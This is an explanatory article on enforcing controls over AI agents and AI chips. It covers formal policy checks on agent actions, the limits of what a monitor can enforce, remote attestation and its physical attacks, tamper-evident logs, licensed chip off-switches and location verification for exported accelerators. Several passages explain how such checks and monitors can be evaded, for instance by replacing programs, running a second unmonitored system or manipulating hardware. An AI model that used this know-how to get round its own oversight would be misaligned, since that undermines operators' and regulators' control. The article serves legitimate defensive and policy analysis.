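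The percentages shouldn't be generalized to all customer service, because Palumbo and colleagues chose each task to provoke a particular kind of violation and wrote rules to match. The comparison is still useful, because a company would want a control to hold in situations like these, and an enforced rule applies however persistent the customer is.

However, the guarantee covers only how the check applies the rules to the facts it receives. A payment amount can be read from a field with little room for error, but a helper function has to extract a customer's reason for cancelling from a conversation. If that function misreads the conversation, the check correctly applies the rule to the wrong reason. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) accounts for this uncertainty by attaching probabilities to the observed facts and carrying them through Datalog rules. The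 company would then have to decide how probable a violation must be before the check blocks an action.

Palumbo and colleagues also assume that the check and the computers and network it runs on are trustworthy. Their design protects a company from its agent, but the company's administrator could still replace the rules with more lenient ones, so it doesn't protect an insurer from the company. For the 5,000-euro limit to be mandatory, the bank or some other outsider would have to hold both the rules and the credential.

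### How the defences compare

Li and colleagues rated eleven kinds of defence for AI agents against Anderson's three requirements, which are that a control be always invoked, tamper-proof and verifiable. Four of the defences work through the model's input, including rules in the model's instructions and training to give the operator's instructions priority over text from elsewhere. None of the four is tamper-proof or verifiable, and only the two that involve training received partial credit for being always invoked.

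The other seven defences sit outside the model, and all of them met the first two requirements. Only three were also fully verifiable: sandboxes, which confine the whole agent to a restricted part of the computer; special languages for writing constraints; and formal policy engines of the kind that Palumbo and colleagues built. The remaining four received partial credit. To be fully verifiable under Li and colleagues' strict test, a defence needed a policy that someone could check in advance, which is impossible if a language model makes part of the decision. A monitoring model has a further weakness because the action it has to read and judge was written by the agent.

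These ratings apply to types of mechanism, not particular products. Li and colleagues' experiments with the coding agents show how a check that is sound in principle can miss a route in practice. They also looked in the agents for equivalents of 116 mechanisms found in ordinary operating systems. Eleven had a true equivalent and 65 had none, and most of those 65 were protections. But 84 of the 116 verdicts rest on analysis of documentation and design, without an experiment or other direct evidence, and a product update could change some of them.

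### What a monitor can enforce

Even a perfectly installed check can't enforce every rule. In *Enforceable Security Policies*, Schneider (2000) worked out which rules a monitor can enforce if it can only watch a program run and halt it.

A monitor can enforce the rule "no payment after reading an untrusted document" by remembering only whether the agent has read such a document, and halting the run if the agent then tries to make a payment. A violation of this rule happens at a definite moment, and nothing the agent does later can undo it. Computer scientists call rules with this feature safety properties, and Schneider proved that a monitor that can only halt a run can enforce only safety properties. The daily spending limit is also a safety property, and Basin and colleagues (2012) point out that access rules that depend on past events are too.

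A monitor cannot enforce the rule "every refund is eventually paid" by halting the agent. Even if a customer has waited three weeks for a refund, the agent could still pay it tomorrow, so the monitor never observes a violation. *Science of Security Historical Perspective* states the underlying restriction that a monitor can reject a run only on the basis of what has happened so far. Halting the agent would also prevent it from paying any refunds. A 14-day deadline would let the monitor detect a violation, but stopping the agent on the fifteenth day would not get the customer the money.

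Some rules about information pose a different problem, because a single run doesn't show whether they were broken. Suppose the company is willing to pay up to 4,500 euros for a pump and wants to keep this limit from the supplier. The rule might be that the agent's offers must not depend on the limit. The agent offers 4,000 euros. Checking whether it broke the rule would require knowing what it would have offered if the limit had been 6,000 euros. The monitor can observe only the actual run, which looks the same whether or not the agent used the limit.

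The company can replace such a rule with a stricter one that a monitor can enforce, for example by forbidding the agent to write to suppliers once it has read the maximum price. Similarly, one set of rules in Palumbo and colleagues' email test blocked all email to outsiders after the agent had read both sensitive data and an untrusted file. Stricter rules like these also stop harmless messages, such as one asking for a supplier's opening hours. If that happens often, the company has a reason to remove the check.

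### Monitors that change actions

*Edit automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) describes monitors that can not only halt a program but also suppress a single action and let the program continue, or insert an action of their own. It shows that such monitors can enforce some rules that are not safety properties.

Suppose every payment must have a matching entry in the accounts, and the agent normally pays first and makes the entry afterwards. A monitor that can only halt the agent must either stop the payment, even though the agent would normally make the entry next, or let it through without knowing whether the entry will follow. A monitor that can edit the agent's actions could hold the payment back, wait for the entry and then release both. It could also deal with the unpaid refunds by making the payments itself. Palumbo and colleagues' rule language also allows such changes, since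 a rule can specify how to transform an action before it goes ahead.

A monitor that can insert payments or hold them back, as well as block them, is more dangerous if it has a fault. A faulty monitor that can only block payments causes delays, but one that can insert payments can lose money. Even holding a payment back can cost the company a supplier's discount if the discount expires in the meantime. The additional powers also require more code, which makes the monitor harder to verify. A spending limit doesn't need these powers, and a company would do well to leave them out.

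### Enforcing the wrong rule

A check can enforce a rule perfectly and still allow an unwanted action. In three of the failed airline bookings, GPT-5.2 either left out a passenger or charged the customer's credit card when it should have used a travel certificate. No rule prohibited this, so the check allowed the bookings. Palumbo and colleagues' method guarantees that the agent follows the rules as written, but they leave open how to establish that the rules are complete.

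Company policies are usually written in ordinary prose, so someone has to translate them into formal rules. Palumbo and colleagues wrote their rules with the help of an AI coding assistant and then reviewed them by hand. AEGIS can also use a language model to turn a description into a formal rule. It is better to use a model to write the rule than to perform the check, because a person can read the finished rule before it takes effect and the rule stays the same from one invoice to the next. But the reviewer has to notice what the rule leaves out, which is harder than spotting a mistake in it. The company could run a new rule over last year's orders to see what it would have blocked. This would quickly reveal a rule that is too strict, but would less reliably reveal one that is too lenient, since nobody has marked the frauds that went unnoticed.

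Sending doubtful payments to a person is a partial remedy. It helps only if the person's answer depends on the payment, which the term E[π′] measures in the off-switch game. A reviewer with two hundred requests to check in a morning may approve them all, in which case π′ is zero and the review only delays the payments.

The spending limit also has a gap. If a fraudster gets onto the list of approved suppliers and sends an invoice for 4,900 euros every morning, the check will approve every payment, as long as the agent's other purchases don't take the day's total above 5,000. Wu and colleagues explicitly exclude this kind of problem from their guarantees, which don't cover whether the evidence is true or whether the instruction reflects what the person wanted. A lower limit would reduce the daily loss but also block the 4,200-euro pump.

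## Proving that the required control is still running

If the company runs the spending check on its own server, an administrator can replace the approved program with one that has the same name and allows every order. The replacement could keep writing normal-looking log entries, and the insurer that demanded the 5,000-euro limit might not notice until it received a large claim. A regulator that requires an operator to run an approved filter beside its language model has the same problem, and so does a customer who pays extra for that filter.

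Remote attestation identifies the program a server is running, using a part of the machine that the administrator can't reprogram. An inspector who visits the company could be misled, because the administrator could restore the approved program the evening before. An ordinary network query is also unreliable if the replacement program generates the reply.

### From a key in the chip to a payment

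Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, describe the general design for the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops the internet's technical standards. They separate the machine that produces evidence about itself, the verifier that judges the evidence, and the party that acts on the verdict. In the purchasing example, the company's server would produce the evidence, and the bank could both judge it and act on it. The chain has five steps:

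1. **A key in the hardware.** The processor contains a secret signing key, and its manufacturer certifies the matching public key, which lets anyone check a signature but not produce one.
2. **Measured start-up.** When the server starts, code in read-only memory computes a fingerprint of the next program before launching it. That program does the same for the operating system, which does the same for the spending check. A fingerprint is a short number computed from a whole file, and changing a single digit in the file produces a completely different number.
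3. **A signed report.** The bank sends the server a random number, called a nonce. The processor signs the nonce together with the fingerprints. The administrator can't save a report from an honest day and send it later, because the old report contains the wrong number.
4. **Comparison.** The bank checks the signature and the nonce, then compares the fingerprints with those of the versions the insurer has approved.
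5. **Release.** If everything matches, the bank sends the spending check a credential that allows it to make payments for one day. A replacement program would have a different fingerprint, so it would get no credential and couldn't pay anyone.

The last step makes attestation a control, because without that step the bank would only learn that something was wrong. The step also makes the arrangement fail-closed. Birkholz and colleagues have the relying party treat a machine as non-compliant until there is proof that it complies.

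The credential must reach only the program that the report describes, and no other program on the same server. *Double Blind Evals* (2026), a proposal for confidential safety audits of AI models, has the protected program create a new key pair each time it starts and put the public key in the signed report. The bank can then encrypt the credential with that key so only that program can read it. Each participant in the proposal also verifies the report itself, so the insurer would not have to rely on the bank's verification.

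The reports can be trusted only if the key stays secret. Birkholz and colleagues note that in many cases even a device's owner must not be able to extract the key, since anyone who has it can forge reports. The factory needs protection too, because if it generates keys outside the chips, anyone who copies them can forge reports that appear to come from machines in other people's buildings.

### What the fingerprint has to cover

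If the number 5,000 is in a settings file that nobody measures, the administrator can change it to 50,000 and the report will still match. The designers therefore have to include the settings in the measurement.

They can't do this with the running total, because it changes with every order. The program could sign the total before saving it to disk, but this morning's copy, which shows no spending, also has a valid signature. To recognise an old copy, the program needs a hardware counter that only goes up. Alternatively, the bank can keep the total itself, but then it could also enforce the limit, and nobody would need to attest the company's server. Attestation is more useful for rules that depend on information the company won't share, such as the text of its contracts with suppliers.

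The lack of a trusted clock is easier to deal with. Birkholz and colleagues point out that many protected environments have no clock of their own and can't rely on an outside one. If the bank issues a new credential every morning, the bank's clock determines when each new day begins.

Updates are a more persistent problem because every repair changes the program's fingerprint. Somebody has to approve the new version before the bank will accept it, and until then the company either runs the faulty version or stops buying. The insurer also has to remove old versions from the approved list, or an administrator could reinstall one with a known flaw.

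A matching report describes the software that the machine loaded when it started, possibly weeks ago. If an attacker later takes over the running program through a fault in how it reads invoices, the start-up fingerprints stay the same. Regular restarts limit how long such an intrusion lasts but don't repair the fault. Birkholz and colleagues describe a more forceful arrangement in which a timer in protected hardware restarts the machine unless the timer keeps receiving fresh proof that the machine is healthy.

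### Confidential computing

Measured start-up doesn't prevent an administrator from altering a program's memory while it runs. Confidential computing addresses this with a trusted execution environment, a part of the machine that the processor isolates from the rest, including the operating system. The processor encrypts this environment's memory with keys that software can't read and blocks other programs from accessing it.

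Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system, so the company can move existing software into it unchanged. However, the insurer's reviewer then has to trust an entire operating system, which is hard to reconcile with Anderson's requirement that a check be small enough to verify. *EnclaveX* (2026) describes a platform, SCONE, that keeps the trusted part small by protecting individual services, an approach that would suit the one-line spending rule well.

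The spending check can run on an ordinary processor, but a large language model needs AI accelerators, chips specialised for its calculations. If an insurer relied on the model's trained refusals, the verifier would therefore need evidence from both the processor and the accelerator. With NVIDIA's H100, according to *EnclaveX*, the protected virtual machine sends the accelerator a nonce, and the accelerator returns a signed report on its own state. The two chips can also encrypt the data that passes between them. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) says this protects the model's weights, the prompts and the results.

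Customers of hosted models can rarely use any of this. *Beyond Training* (2026) examined four AI vendors' interfaces and found that none exposed NVIDIA's confidential computing to customers. Google, for example, rents out protected virtual machines but doesn't offer attested execution through its Gemini interface. The foreman's company would have to take the provider's word for which model and filter had handled its request. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) concludes that confidential computing on accelerators still needs research and development before regulators could depend on it.

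### When the owner is the adversary

A typical customer for confidential computing is a hospital that rents servers from a cloud company and doesn't want the company's administrators to read its patient records. The hospital needs protection from software the company controls, but it relies on the company to keep strangers away from the machines. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that manufacturers have built confidential computing environments to resist software attacks, and have accepted weaker resistance to physical attacks in return for very little loss of speed. The survey concludes that a verifier must judge the machine's surroundings separately from its attestation.

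Research prototypes make the same assumption. *PAL\*M* (2026), a system for attesting properties of large generative models, assumes an adversary who controls the host machine's software but cannot carry out physical attacks or swap accelerators.

The operator of an AI system may have both a motive to defeat a mandatory control and physical access to the servers. NIST, the US standards agency, describes the physical platform as the first layer of any layered approach to security, and here a potential adversary controls that layer. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a draft standard, calls for accelerators that sign their start-up measurements with hardware-protected keys, combined with limits on who may enter the facility unescorted. But the operator decides who needs an escort, so those limits do not constrain the operator itself.

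In 2025, academic researchers showed that someone with physical access to a server could undermine the attestation of Intel and AMD processors at low cost. According to SecurityWeek, they showed that such a person could also undermine the attestation of NVIDIA accelerators.

The manufacturers replied that they had never promised their products would prevent this. Intel said the attacks fell outside the protection its memory encryption offers, as it had stated in 2021, and that it didn't plan to list them in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. It kept this position in *TEE.fail* (2025), after further findings in October. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD announced no plans for a fix, also because physical attacks were out of scope. In *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025), the security writer Schneier objected that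 trusted execution environments are supposed to protect against physical access.

The manufacturers published the exclusion, and a hospital that has chosen a reputable cloud company may reasonably accept it. The exclusion is harder for an insurer to accept when the server is in the policyholder's basement.

The manufacturers have since made some improvements, but their notices describe no general remedy for the 2025 findings:

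- AMD released fixes in December 2025 for a different flaw that required physical access. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes them as additional protection against an attack outside the product's threat model.
- In May 2026, AMD (2026) issued fixes for further flaws in its processors' security functions. A local administrator could have exploited one of them, which is a reminder that the protection against software attacks also needs repairs.
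- In April 2026, Intel (2026) revised a technical paper, first released in November 2025, that sets out what its memory protection covers. Against physical attacks, the standard mode protects secrecy only partly and doesn't protect the data from alteration. A stronger mode adds partial protection from alteration. Neither mode prevents a physical attacker from replaying old data.

The stronger mode was already available on Intel's recent server processors. Intel says it can help against one of the attacks published in 2025.

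### Putting the machine in someone else's building

The insurer could require the company to run the spending check on a rented server in an independent data centre, where the company's administrator can't open the case. The insurer would then need to know that the server is there, and an ordinary attestation doesn't show where a machine is. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) proposes adding a second proof, based on a key that belongs to the data centre, so that the report ties the software to a known site. The scheme assumes the data centre is a disinterested third party that would lose more from a damaged reputation than it could gain by tampering.

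*A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026), a July 2026 draft by Intel staff, describes a related scheme in which a signed statement says that a particular machine belongs to a named owner. The bank could use it to confirm that the attested server belongs to the cloud company the insurer has approved. The statement is signed by the owner, the cloud company or whoever manages the machines, not by Intel, so it adds little if the insurer distrusts the signer. A machine can also change hands while its statement is still valid, because statements last five years by default, although the draft recommends shorter periods.

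A manufacturing company can rent a server from a host with no stake in its pump purchases. An AI developer will have much more trouble finding such a host if it owns its data centres or rents them from one of its investors.

### Devices built for hostile hands

Banks have long had to protect keys in places they don't control, and they do so with smaller devices called hardware security modules. These are sealed computers that store cryptographic keys and use them internally, so the keys never leave in readable form. Some modules can also run small programs, so the bank could put both the payment credential and the 5,000-euro rule inside one and deliver it to the company.

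The US and Canadian governments certify such modules under a standard called FIPS 140-3, which has four levels. They differ in many respects, but the physical requirements are roughly these:

| Level | Physical protection |
|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary production-quality components |
| 2 | Opening the module leaves visible traces, for example on a seal |
| 3 | A strong enclosure; if it has doors or removable covers, opening them erases the keys |
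| 4 | Sensors around the whole module erase the keys if anyone penetrates it from any side; the module also protects itself against abnormal voltage and temperature |

If a certificate doesn't state a level, the insurer can't tell from it whether the module erases its keys when someone opens it. An accredited laboratory examines the design documents and tests the module against the requirements for its level. These cover the enclosure, the cryptographic functions, the module's self-tests, how it identifies its administrators and how it erases keys. The certificate applies to a particular version of the hardware and its built-in software, so it isn't evidence that a spending rule added later is correct.

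The module also has an administrator, who can normally replace keys and install software. If the company is the administrator, it can remove the limit without opening the case, so the bank would have to keep the administrator's credentials. Payment terminals generally work this way. The shop has the terminal on its counter, but the payment company controls the keys and the terminal accepts only authenticated software.

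The card industry sets rules for these terminals in a programme called PCI PTS. A terminal that detects drilling or an opened case must immediately stop working and erase its secret data. It must also encrypt the customer's PIN and regularly check its own integrity. Testing laboratories estimate how hard an attack would be by awarding points for the time, skill, knowledge of the device and equipment it requires, and the terminal must reach a minimum score. The laboratories distinguish between working out an attack and carrying it out on another terminal of the same type. This distinction also matters for mandatory controls, because an expert might spend months on the first device and then sell instructions that take an afternoon to follow.

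Because of the points, a PCI PTS approval gives a better idea of the effort an adversary would need than a statement that a product is "secure". The points resemble the classes of attacker in the RAND report, except that the laboratory can assume the attacker has the terminal on a workbench. Approvals expire, so manufacturers can't rely indefinitely on a test against old techniques.

Erasing keys can make a device unusable even when no one has attacked it. A failed battery or a hard knock can set off the sensors, and the company then has to wait for a new device before it can buy anything.

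An AI server would also be difficult to protect in the same way. A payment terminal uses little power and has only a few secrets to guard, while an AI server contains several accelerators that need constant cooling and frequent maintenance. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), which drew on a workshop of specialists in hardware security, machine learning and policy, lists tamper protection that can withstand well-resourced attackers, possibly including states, as an open challenge. The bank can avoid this problem for the spending limit by leaving the model on an ordinary server and putting only the small check in a protected device, but a safeguard inside the model's weights is harder to move to a separate device.

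### Logs that nobody can quietly rewrite

If an administrator defeats the check, a good log can still reveal it. In a log like that of AEGIS, each record contains the previous one's fingerprint, but whoever controls the signing key can rewrite the whole chain and sign it again. Deleting the latest records is even easier, because the remaining ones still form a valid chain.

The company can rule this out by sending the insurer the latest fingerprint every hour. This short number depends on every earlier record, so the company can't alter anything older than an hour without causing a mismatch. The insurer learns nothing about the orders until there is a dispute and it asks to see the records. If the auditor also receives the fingerprints, the auditor and insurer can compare them to check that the company isn't keeping a separate log for each.

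A simple chain is slow to check because the auditor has to recompute it record by record. Many append-only logs therefore arrange the fingerprints in a tree, combining them in pairs, then pairing the results, until a single fingerprint remains at the top. Proving that one order is in a log of n orders then takes about log₂ n fingerprints, or about 20 for a million orders. A similar proof shows that today's log contains all of yesterday's log unchanged.

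Suppose an administrator gets a 9,000-euro payment past the check. If the payment is in the log, the insurer can see that it exceeded the limit. If it isn't, the bank statement shows a payment with no matching log entry. An administrator who controls the program could log a false amount before the next hourly fingerprint is sent off-site, but that amount would still disagree with the bank statement. The insurer would then have grounds to refuse a claim, and the prospect of refusal may deter the company, although none of this recovers the money.

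The insurer can also keep a public log of approved program versions. A vendor that wanted to give a favoured customer a more lenient version would then have to publish that version's fingerprint, or the bank would reject it.

### What attestation cannot show

An approved program passes attestation even if it is faulty. The version of the spending check that counted Swedish kronor as euros would have produced a match every morning. Evidence about the hardware also doesn't establish what an agent may do with it. *Who Governs the Machine?* argues that verifiers need "capability attestation", which would cover the tools an agent can use, the data it can reach and the restrictions on its behaviour. The company could include its list of tools in the measured files, but someone would still have to judge whether an agent with those tools could get around the limit.

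Attestation also cannot rule out a second system. The company could keep the approved server running as required while another agent, on a computer the insurer doesn't know about, buys pumps through an account at a different bank. Every attestation report would be true, but the check would no longer provide complete mediation, because the second agent's purchases would bypass it. An auditor who must confirm that a company shut down a model as ordered faces the same problem.

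*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording the traffic between a data centre's computing clusters and the outside world. The recordings would provide raw evidence of how the operator uses its computers, without requiring both sides to trust the processors. Others would then have to determine whether that use was allowed. The method could help expose unreported work in a known data centre, but not in one the operator has kept secret.

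Unreported purchases are easier to find because the company has to pay its suppliers. The insurer can compare the log with the company's bank statements, as long as the company has disclosed every account.

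## Chips that need permission to run

Attestation and bank statements help only with computers and accounts that somebody knows about. A chip licence could also restrict a secret data centre or a smuggled chip with no internet connection, because each chip would stop when its permission ran out, without needing a command.

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) describes how chip designers could build such a licence into future AI accelerators. An ordinary off switch has to receive a signal, and nobody can reliably send one to a shielded chip in an unknown place. Petrie therefore proposes a dead man's switch, like the handle a train driver must hold to keep the brakes off.

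### One licence, step by step

Petrie's chip contains thousands of small circuits called security blocks. Each block controls a simple but indispensable part of the chip's work. It might, for example, send a packet of data left if its address starts with 0 and right if it starts with 1. A block gets its permission as follows:

1. **Random number.** The block generates a random number of 128 binary digits.
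2. **Request.** The chip collects the numbers from all its blocks. Its owner passes them to an authoriser, which could be a national regulator or a group of countries.
3. **Signed licence.** If the authoriser approves, it signs each number with a secret key. The result is a licence that is valid for that number only.
4. **Check.** The block checks the signature with a public key that is hardwired into the circuit. An old licence fails this check because it belongs to a different number.
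5. **Usage allowance.** A valid licence adds a fixed amount to a counter inside the block.
6. **Countdown.** The counter drops by one with each operation that the block allows.
7. **Halt.** When the counter reaches zero, the block stops the part of the chip it controls until a new licence arrives.

The counter also starts at zero whenever the chip powers up, so the chips in a stolen server won't run after the thief unplugs it. The block doesn't need a trusted clock, because the allowance is measured in operations, not time. Unlike an attestation chip, it also doesn't need to keep a secret, because the only key it stores is a public one, which can't sign licences.

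An attacker usually needs only one successful attack, and one was enough to defeat TAR, the safeguard in a model's weights. Petrie's chip would have thousands of blocks, and an attacker would have to defeat most of them separately without damaging the circuits they control, because damaged circuits would produce wrong results. This argument fails if one flaw affects all the blocks, so Petrie suggests using several block designs on the same chip.

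One of these designs uses no cryptography, in case someone finds a way to break the signatures. The block and the authoriser share 10,000 secret binary digits, and each licence must contain 50 of them, which the block picks at random. An attacker who recorded every licence over five years, about 100 in total, would learn at most 5,000 digits, or half the secret. The attacker would then know about 25 of the next 50 digits and have to guess the rest, which would take roughly 2²⁵ (34 million) attempts, or about a year at one attempt per second.

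### The cost in transistors and signatures

Most of a block consists of the circuit that checks signatures, which needs about 9,000 logic gates. Petrie compares the total with Nvidia's H100 accelerator, which has 80 billion transistors:

- 9,000 gates × 4 transistors = 36,000, or roughly 40,000 transistors per block
- 40,000 × 10,000 blocks = 400 million transistors
- 400 million ÷ 80 billion = 0.5% of the chip

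The blocks would therefore take up very little space, but Petrie warns that placing thousands of them could complicate the chip's physical design.

Issuing the licences is a bigger task. A million chips with 1,000 blocks each, licensed twice a day, would need two billion licences a day, or about 23,000 every second. Chips with 10,000 blocks would need ten times as many. Ordinary servers can sign that fast, but Petrie recommends keeping the keys in hardware security modules and having several independent parties cooperate to use them, which would add to the work.

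Two billion licences a day comes to about 3.7 trillion over five years. Petrie's total is 36 trillion, which would fit 10,000 blocks per chip better than the 1,000 he uses. The difference doesn't affect his conclusion, because even with 36 trillion old licences in circulation, the chance that a block's new random number matches one of them is about 1 in 10²⁵.

The requests also have to be sent outside the building. A 128-bit number takes up 16 bytes, so 1,000 blocks would send out 16 kilobytes, close to Petrie's estimate of about 10 kilobytes. That is very little data, but some operators keep their most valuable models on computers with no outside connection. They may not want to send out random-looking numbers, because encrypted secrets look random too.

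### What the design takes for granted

Petrie's proposal is a paper design, without a prototype or test results. It would work only if several assumptions held:

- Auditors have examined the chip's physical layout and confirmed that every route for calculations and data passes through several blocks.
- The factory has built the chip that the auditors approved. Petrie would check this by taking apart and imaging a sample.
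- Nobody steals the signing keys, which would allow the thief to license any chip, and nobody destroys every copy, which would disable the chips permanently.
- The random numbers are unpredictable and the signatures are hard to forge.

The layout audit checks for complete mediation inside the chip. A block of 40,000 transistors is small enough to examine closely, as Anderson's verifiability requirement demands. But the auditors also have to confirm that nothing among the chip's 80 billion transistors provides a way around the blocks, which is much harder than reading a one-line spending rule.

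The main adversary Petrie considers is a secret project that has a billion dollars but no state backing and wants to unlock more than 10,000 chips. Such a project would have the budget of the top class of attacker on RAND's scale, but not the state infrastructure. Petrie treats a government that openly attacks chips it holds as a more ambitious case. The design is also not primarily meant to stop someone who spends months unlocking a few chips.

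Even if a chip designer adopted the idea now, the new accelerators would take years to design and manufacture, and longer to replace the old ones. Petrie had earlier proposed a licence in firmware, a chip's built-in software, which would use security hardware that chips already have. This could be deployed much sooner, but a skilled attacker with physical access might have to break only one mechanism.

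### When the licences stop coming

If the connection to the authoriser fails, the chips keep working until their allowances run out. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, so that staff have time to send the requests by satellite or carry them on a storage device. Suppose a licence covers three days of full use. Nobody would notice a one-day outage at the authoriser, but after four days a million accelerators could be idle, along with the hospitals' software and purchasing agents that depend on them. A power cut resets the counters to zero, so a data centre that lost both its electricity and its connection couldn't resume work until new licences arrived, even if the outage lasted only an hour.

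Longer licences reduce this danger, and they help thieves little because stolen chips lose their allowance as soon as they lose power. They are a bigger problem when an operator breaks the rules in its own data centre. If licences covered 30 days of use, a regulator that refused to renew them might wait a month or more for the chips to stop.

### Code locks on nuclear weapons

The United States had a similar problem around 1960, when it kept nuclear weapons in Europe for its NATO allies to use in a war. Small groups of American soldiers guarded weapons on allied bases, and the government worried that someone might take or use one without the president's approval. In 1962 President Kennedy approved permissive action links for these weapons. These locks prevent a weapon from being armed until someone enters a code, which the people guarding it don't normally have.

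A lock on the outside of a nuclear weapon protects it only until somebody removes the lock. Designers therefore put later permissive action links, which keep the weapon locked without the right code, deep inside the warhead among parts it needs to work. Anyone trying to get around such a link has to take the weapon apart and will probably ruin it. Some versions also disable the weapon after too many wrong codes. Petrie places the security transistors right next to the working ones for the same reason, since an attempt to alter one is likely to damage the other.

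Locking a chip is harder in some ways than locking a nuclear weapon. The lock on a stolen warhead has to hold until soldiers recover it, and they would search urgently, whereas a smuggler may have years to work on a chip. A nuclear weapon also needs its code once, if ever, while an accelerator would need permission every few days, and each failure would interrupt somebody's work.

### Locating a chip by signal delay

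Petrie leaves open how the authoriser decides which chips to license. For the US government, the most pressing question is where a chip is, because smugglers have evaded US restrictions on exporting advanced AI chips to China. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* quotes the researcher Erich Grunewald, who explains that a shell company often imports the chips legally into Malaysia or another third country, sends them on to China and then disappears.

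Satellite navigation would give the most precise location, but its signals are too weak to be reliable inside a data centre and are easy to fake. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, recommends measuring how long a chip takes to answer a message. A "landmark" server in a known place sends the chip a message, and the chip signs its answer with a built-in key that proves its identity. No signal travels faster than light, so the server can calculate how far away the chip could possibly be:

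maximum distance = speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

A round trip of 10 milliseconds gives a maximum distance of 300,000 km/s × 0.01 s ÷ 2 = 1,500 km. The chip is probably much closer, because light travels about a third slower in optical fibre and network equipment adds delay. But the 1,500 km limit holds whatever cable the owner uses.

Suppose the landmark is in Singapore and the chip should be across the border in Malaysia. An answer from Shenzhen in southern China, about 2,600 km away, would take at least 17 milliseconds, so an answer within 10 milliseconds shows that the chip is not in Shenzhen.

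The owner can delay the answer but can't make it arrive faster than light would, so tampering with the delay only makes the chip look farther away. If a congested network made a chip in Malaysia take 40 milliseconds to answer, the regulator could tell only that the chip was within 6,000 km of Singapore, a range that includes Beijing. The owner wouldn't have proved where the chip is, and the regulator might send an inspector. The same applies to a chip that stops answering, which IAPS counts as suspicious behaviour.

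Assuming typical network speeds gives a regulator a more precise location but makes the method less secure, because an owner with an unusually fast connection could mislead the regulator. IAPS expects that the method would deter most smugglers but that technically advanced ones could still manipulate it. The method locates only the signing key, so the key has to stay inside the chip.

The landmarks have to be close to the data centres, which affects the cost. Transformer attributes to IAPS an estimate of 100 to 500 new servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. In its own report, IAPS puts the cost of a software-only scheme at less than $1 million for several years, which would only be possible with a much smaller network or existing servers. A demonstration with H100 chips used Google's existing servers. Even the highest estimate is small compared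 with the value of the chips. Nvidia chips worth $1 billion reportedly reached China in three months, and that sum would pay for the largest network for 80 years.

Location checks don't show who is using a chip. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* treats a chip's location, user and use as separate things to verify. A Chinese company can rent computing power from chips in Malaysia, and every location check will correctly show that the chips are still there. The US Commerce Department introduced restrictions on this kind of remote access in November 2026.

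### The Chip Security Act

Members of Congress have tried since May 2025 to mandate checks on exported chips. The original bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025), required location verification within 180 days of becoming law. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version in March 2026, as Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* reported. In June, Bill Huizenga, a Republican sponsor of the bill, offered a more flexible version as an amendment to the annual defence bill.

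The version in Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, sets the Commerce Department these deadlines:

| Time after the act becomes law | Duty of the Commerce Department |
|---|---|
| 210 days | Report to Congress on which mechanisms it plans to propose |
| 270 days | Publish draft rules |
| 1 year | Require a mechanism on exported AI data-centre chips that allows reliable verification of whether someone has illegally diverted them |
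| 2 years, then annually for three years | Report on possible improvements, including what it would cost to tamper with the mechanisms on a large scale |

The mechanism could be outside the chip. Regular inspections would qualify, as would statements from a reliable company that it still has all its chips, or delay measurements with a landmark server. Commerce could set different requirements for different regions and companies. It could also waive them if they placed an undue burden on US competitiveness and conflicted with national security, provided that other export powers had failed to deal with foreign rivals' unregulated chips. It would have to give Congress 30 days' notice, with figures to justify the decision.

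In the terms used for the spending limit, this control would be tamper-evident but not fail-closed. If a check failed, the chip would keep running, though the final rule could require companies to tell the government after a reasonable time to repair the mechanism. The June text states that nothing in it directs Commerce to require anything that may hinder a chip's functions, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Geofencing would stop a chip from working outside a permitted area. This clause prevents officials from reading the act as an instruction to require kill switches, but it doesn't prohibit them, and another clause leaves Commerce's other enforcement powers intact. The text also doesn't direct Commerce to require location checks that need physical changes to the hardware, or to apply the requirements to chips in the United States.

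By November 2026, the Senate's version of the defence bill included the act, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). On 4 December, the journalist Maggie Eastland reported that the last lawmaker whose consent was needed had agreed to put it in the final defence bill. Congress still had to pass that bill, as it has done every year for half a century, before the act could become law. Eastland's unnamed sources described the changes to the act as minimal, but Congress hadn't published the final text, so it was unconfirmed whether the clause about kill switches had survived.

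The choice of mechanism may matter more than the deadlines. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University concluded in September 2026 that signal-based checks were the cheapest option, according to an MIT Technology Review article reported by the news site Infobae. The article also described these checks as the hardest to evade. Inspections, by contrast, show where a chip is only on the day of the visit.

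Critics doubt that the signals would work well enough. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* calls location technology potentially brittle and untested at scale. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports the checks, concedes that software checks are easier to deceive than tamper-proof hardware ones, but argues that they would still deter large smuggling projects, which would have to fake the location of thousands of chips. That is a reasonable case for using the checks to help inspectors decide where to go, but they would be a weak basis for shutting chips down automatically, because a slow network can make an honest owner look suspicious.

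### Nvidia and China

The Chinese government worries instead that American chips may already contain hidden controls. In the summer of 2025, Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia's representatives over suspected tracking functions in the H20, a chip that the US had recently approved for export to China. 3DTested's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs* reports that Nvidia responded in August in English and Chinese. "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware," the company said. It also urged US policymakers to drop their plans for tracking or disabling chips through hardware, which it called a "gift to hackers and hostile actors".

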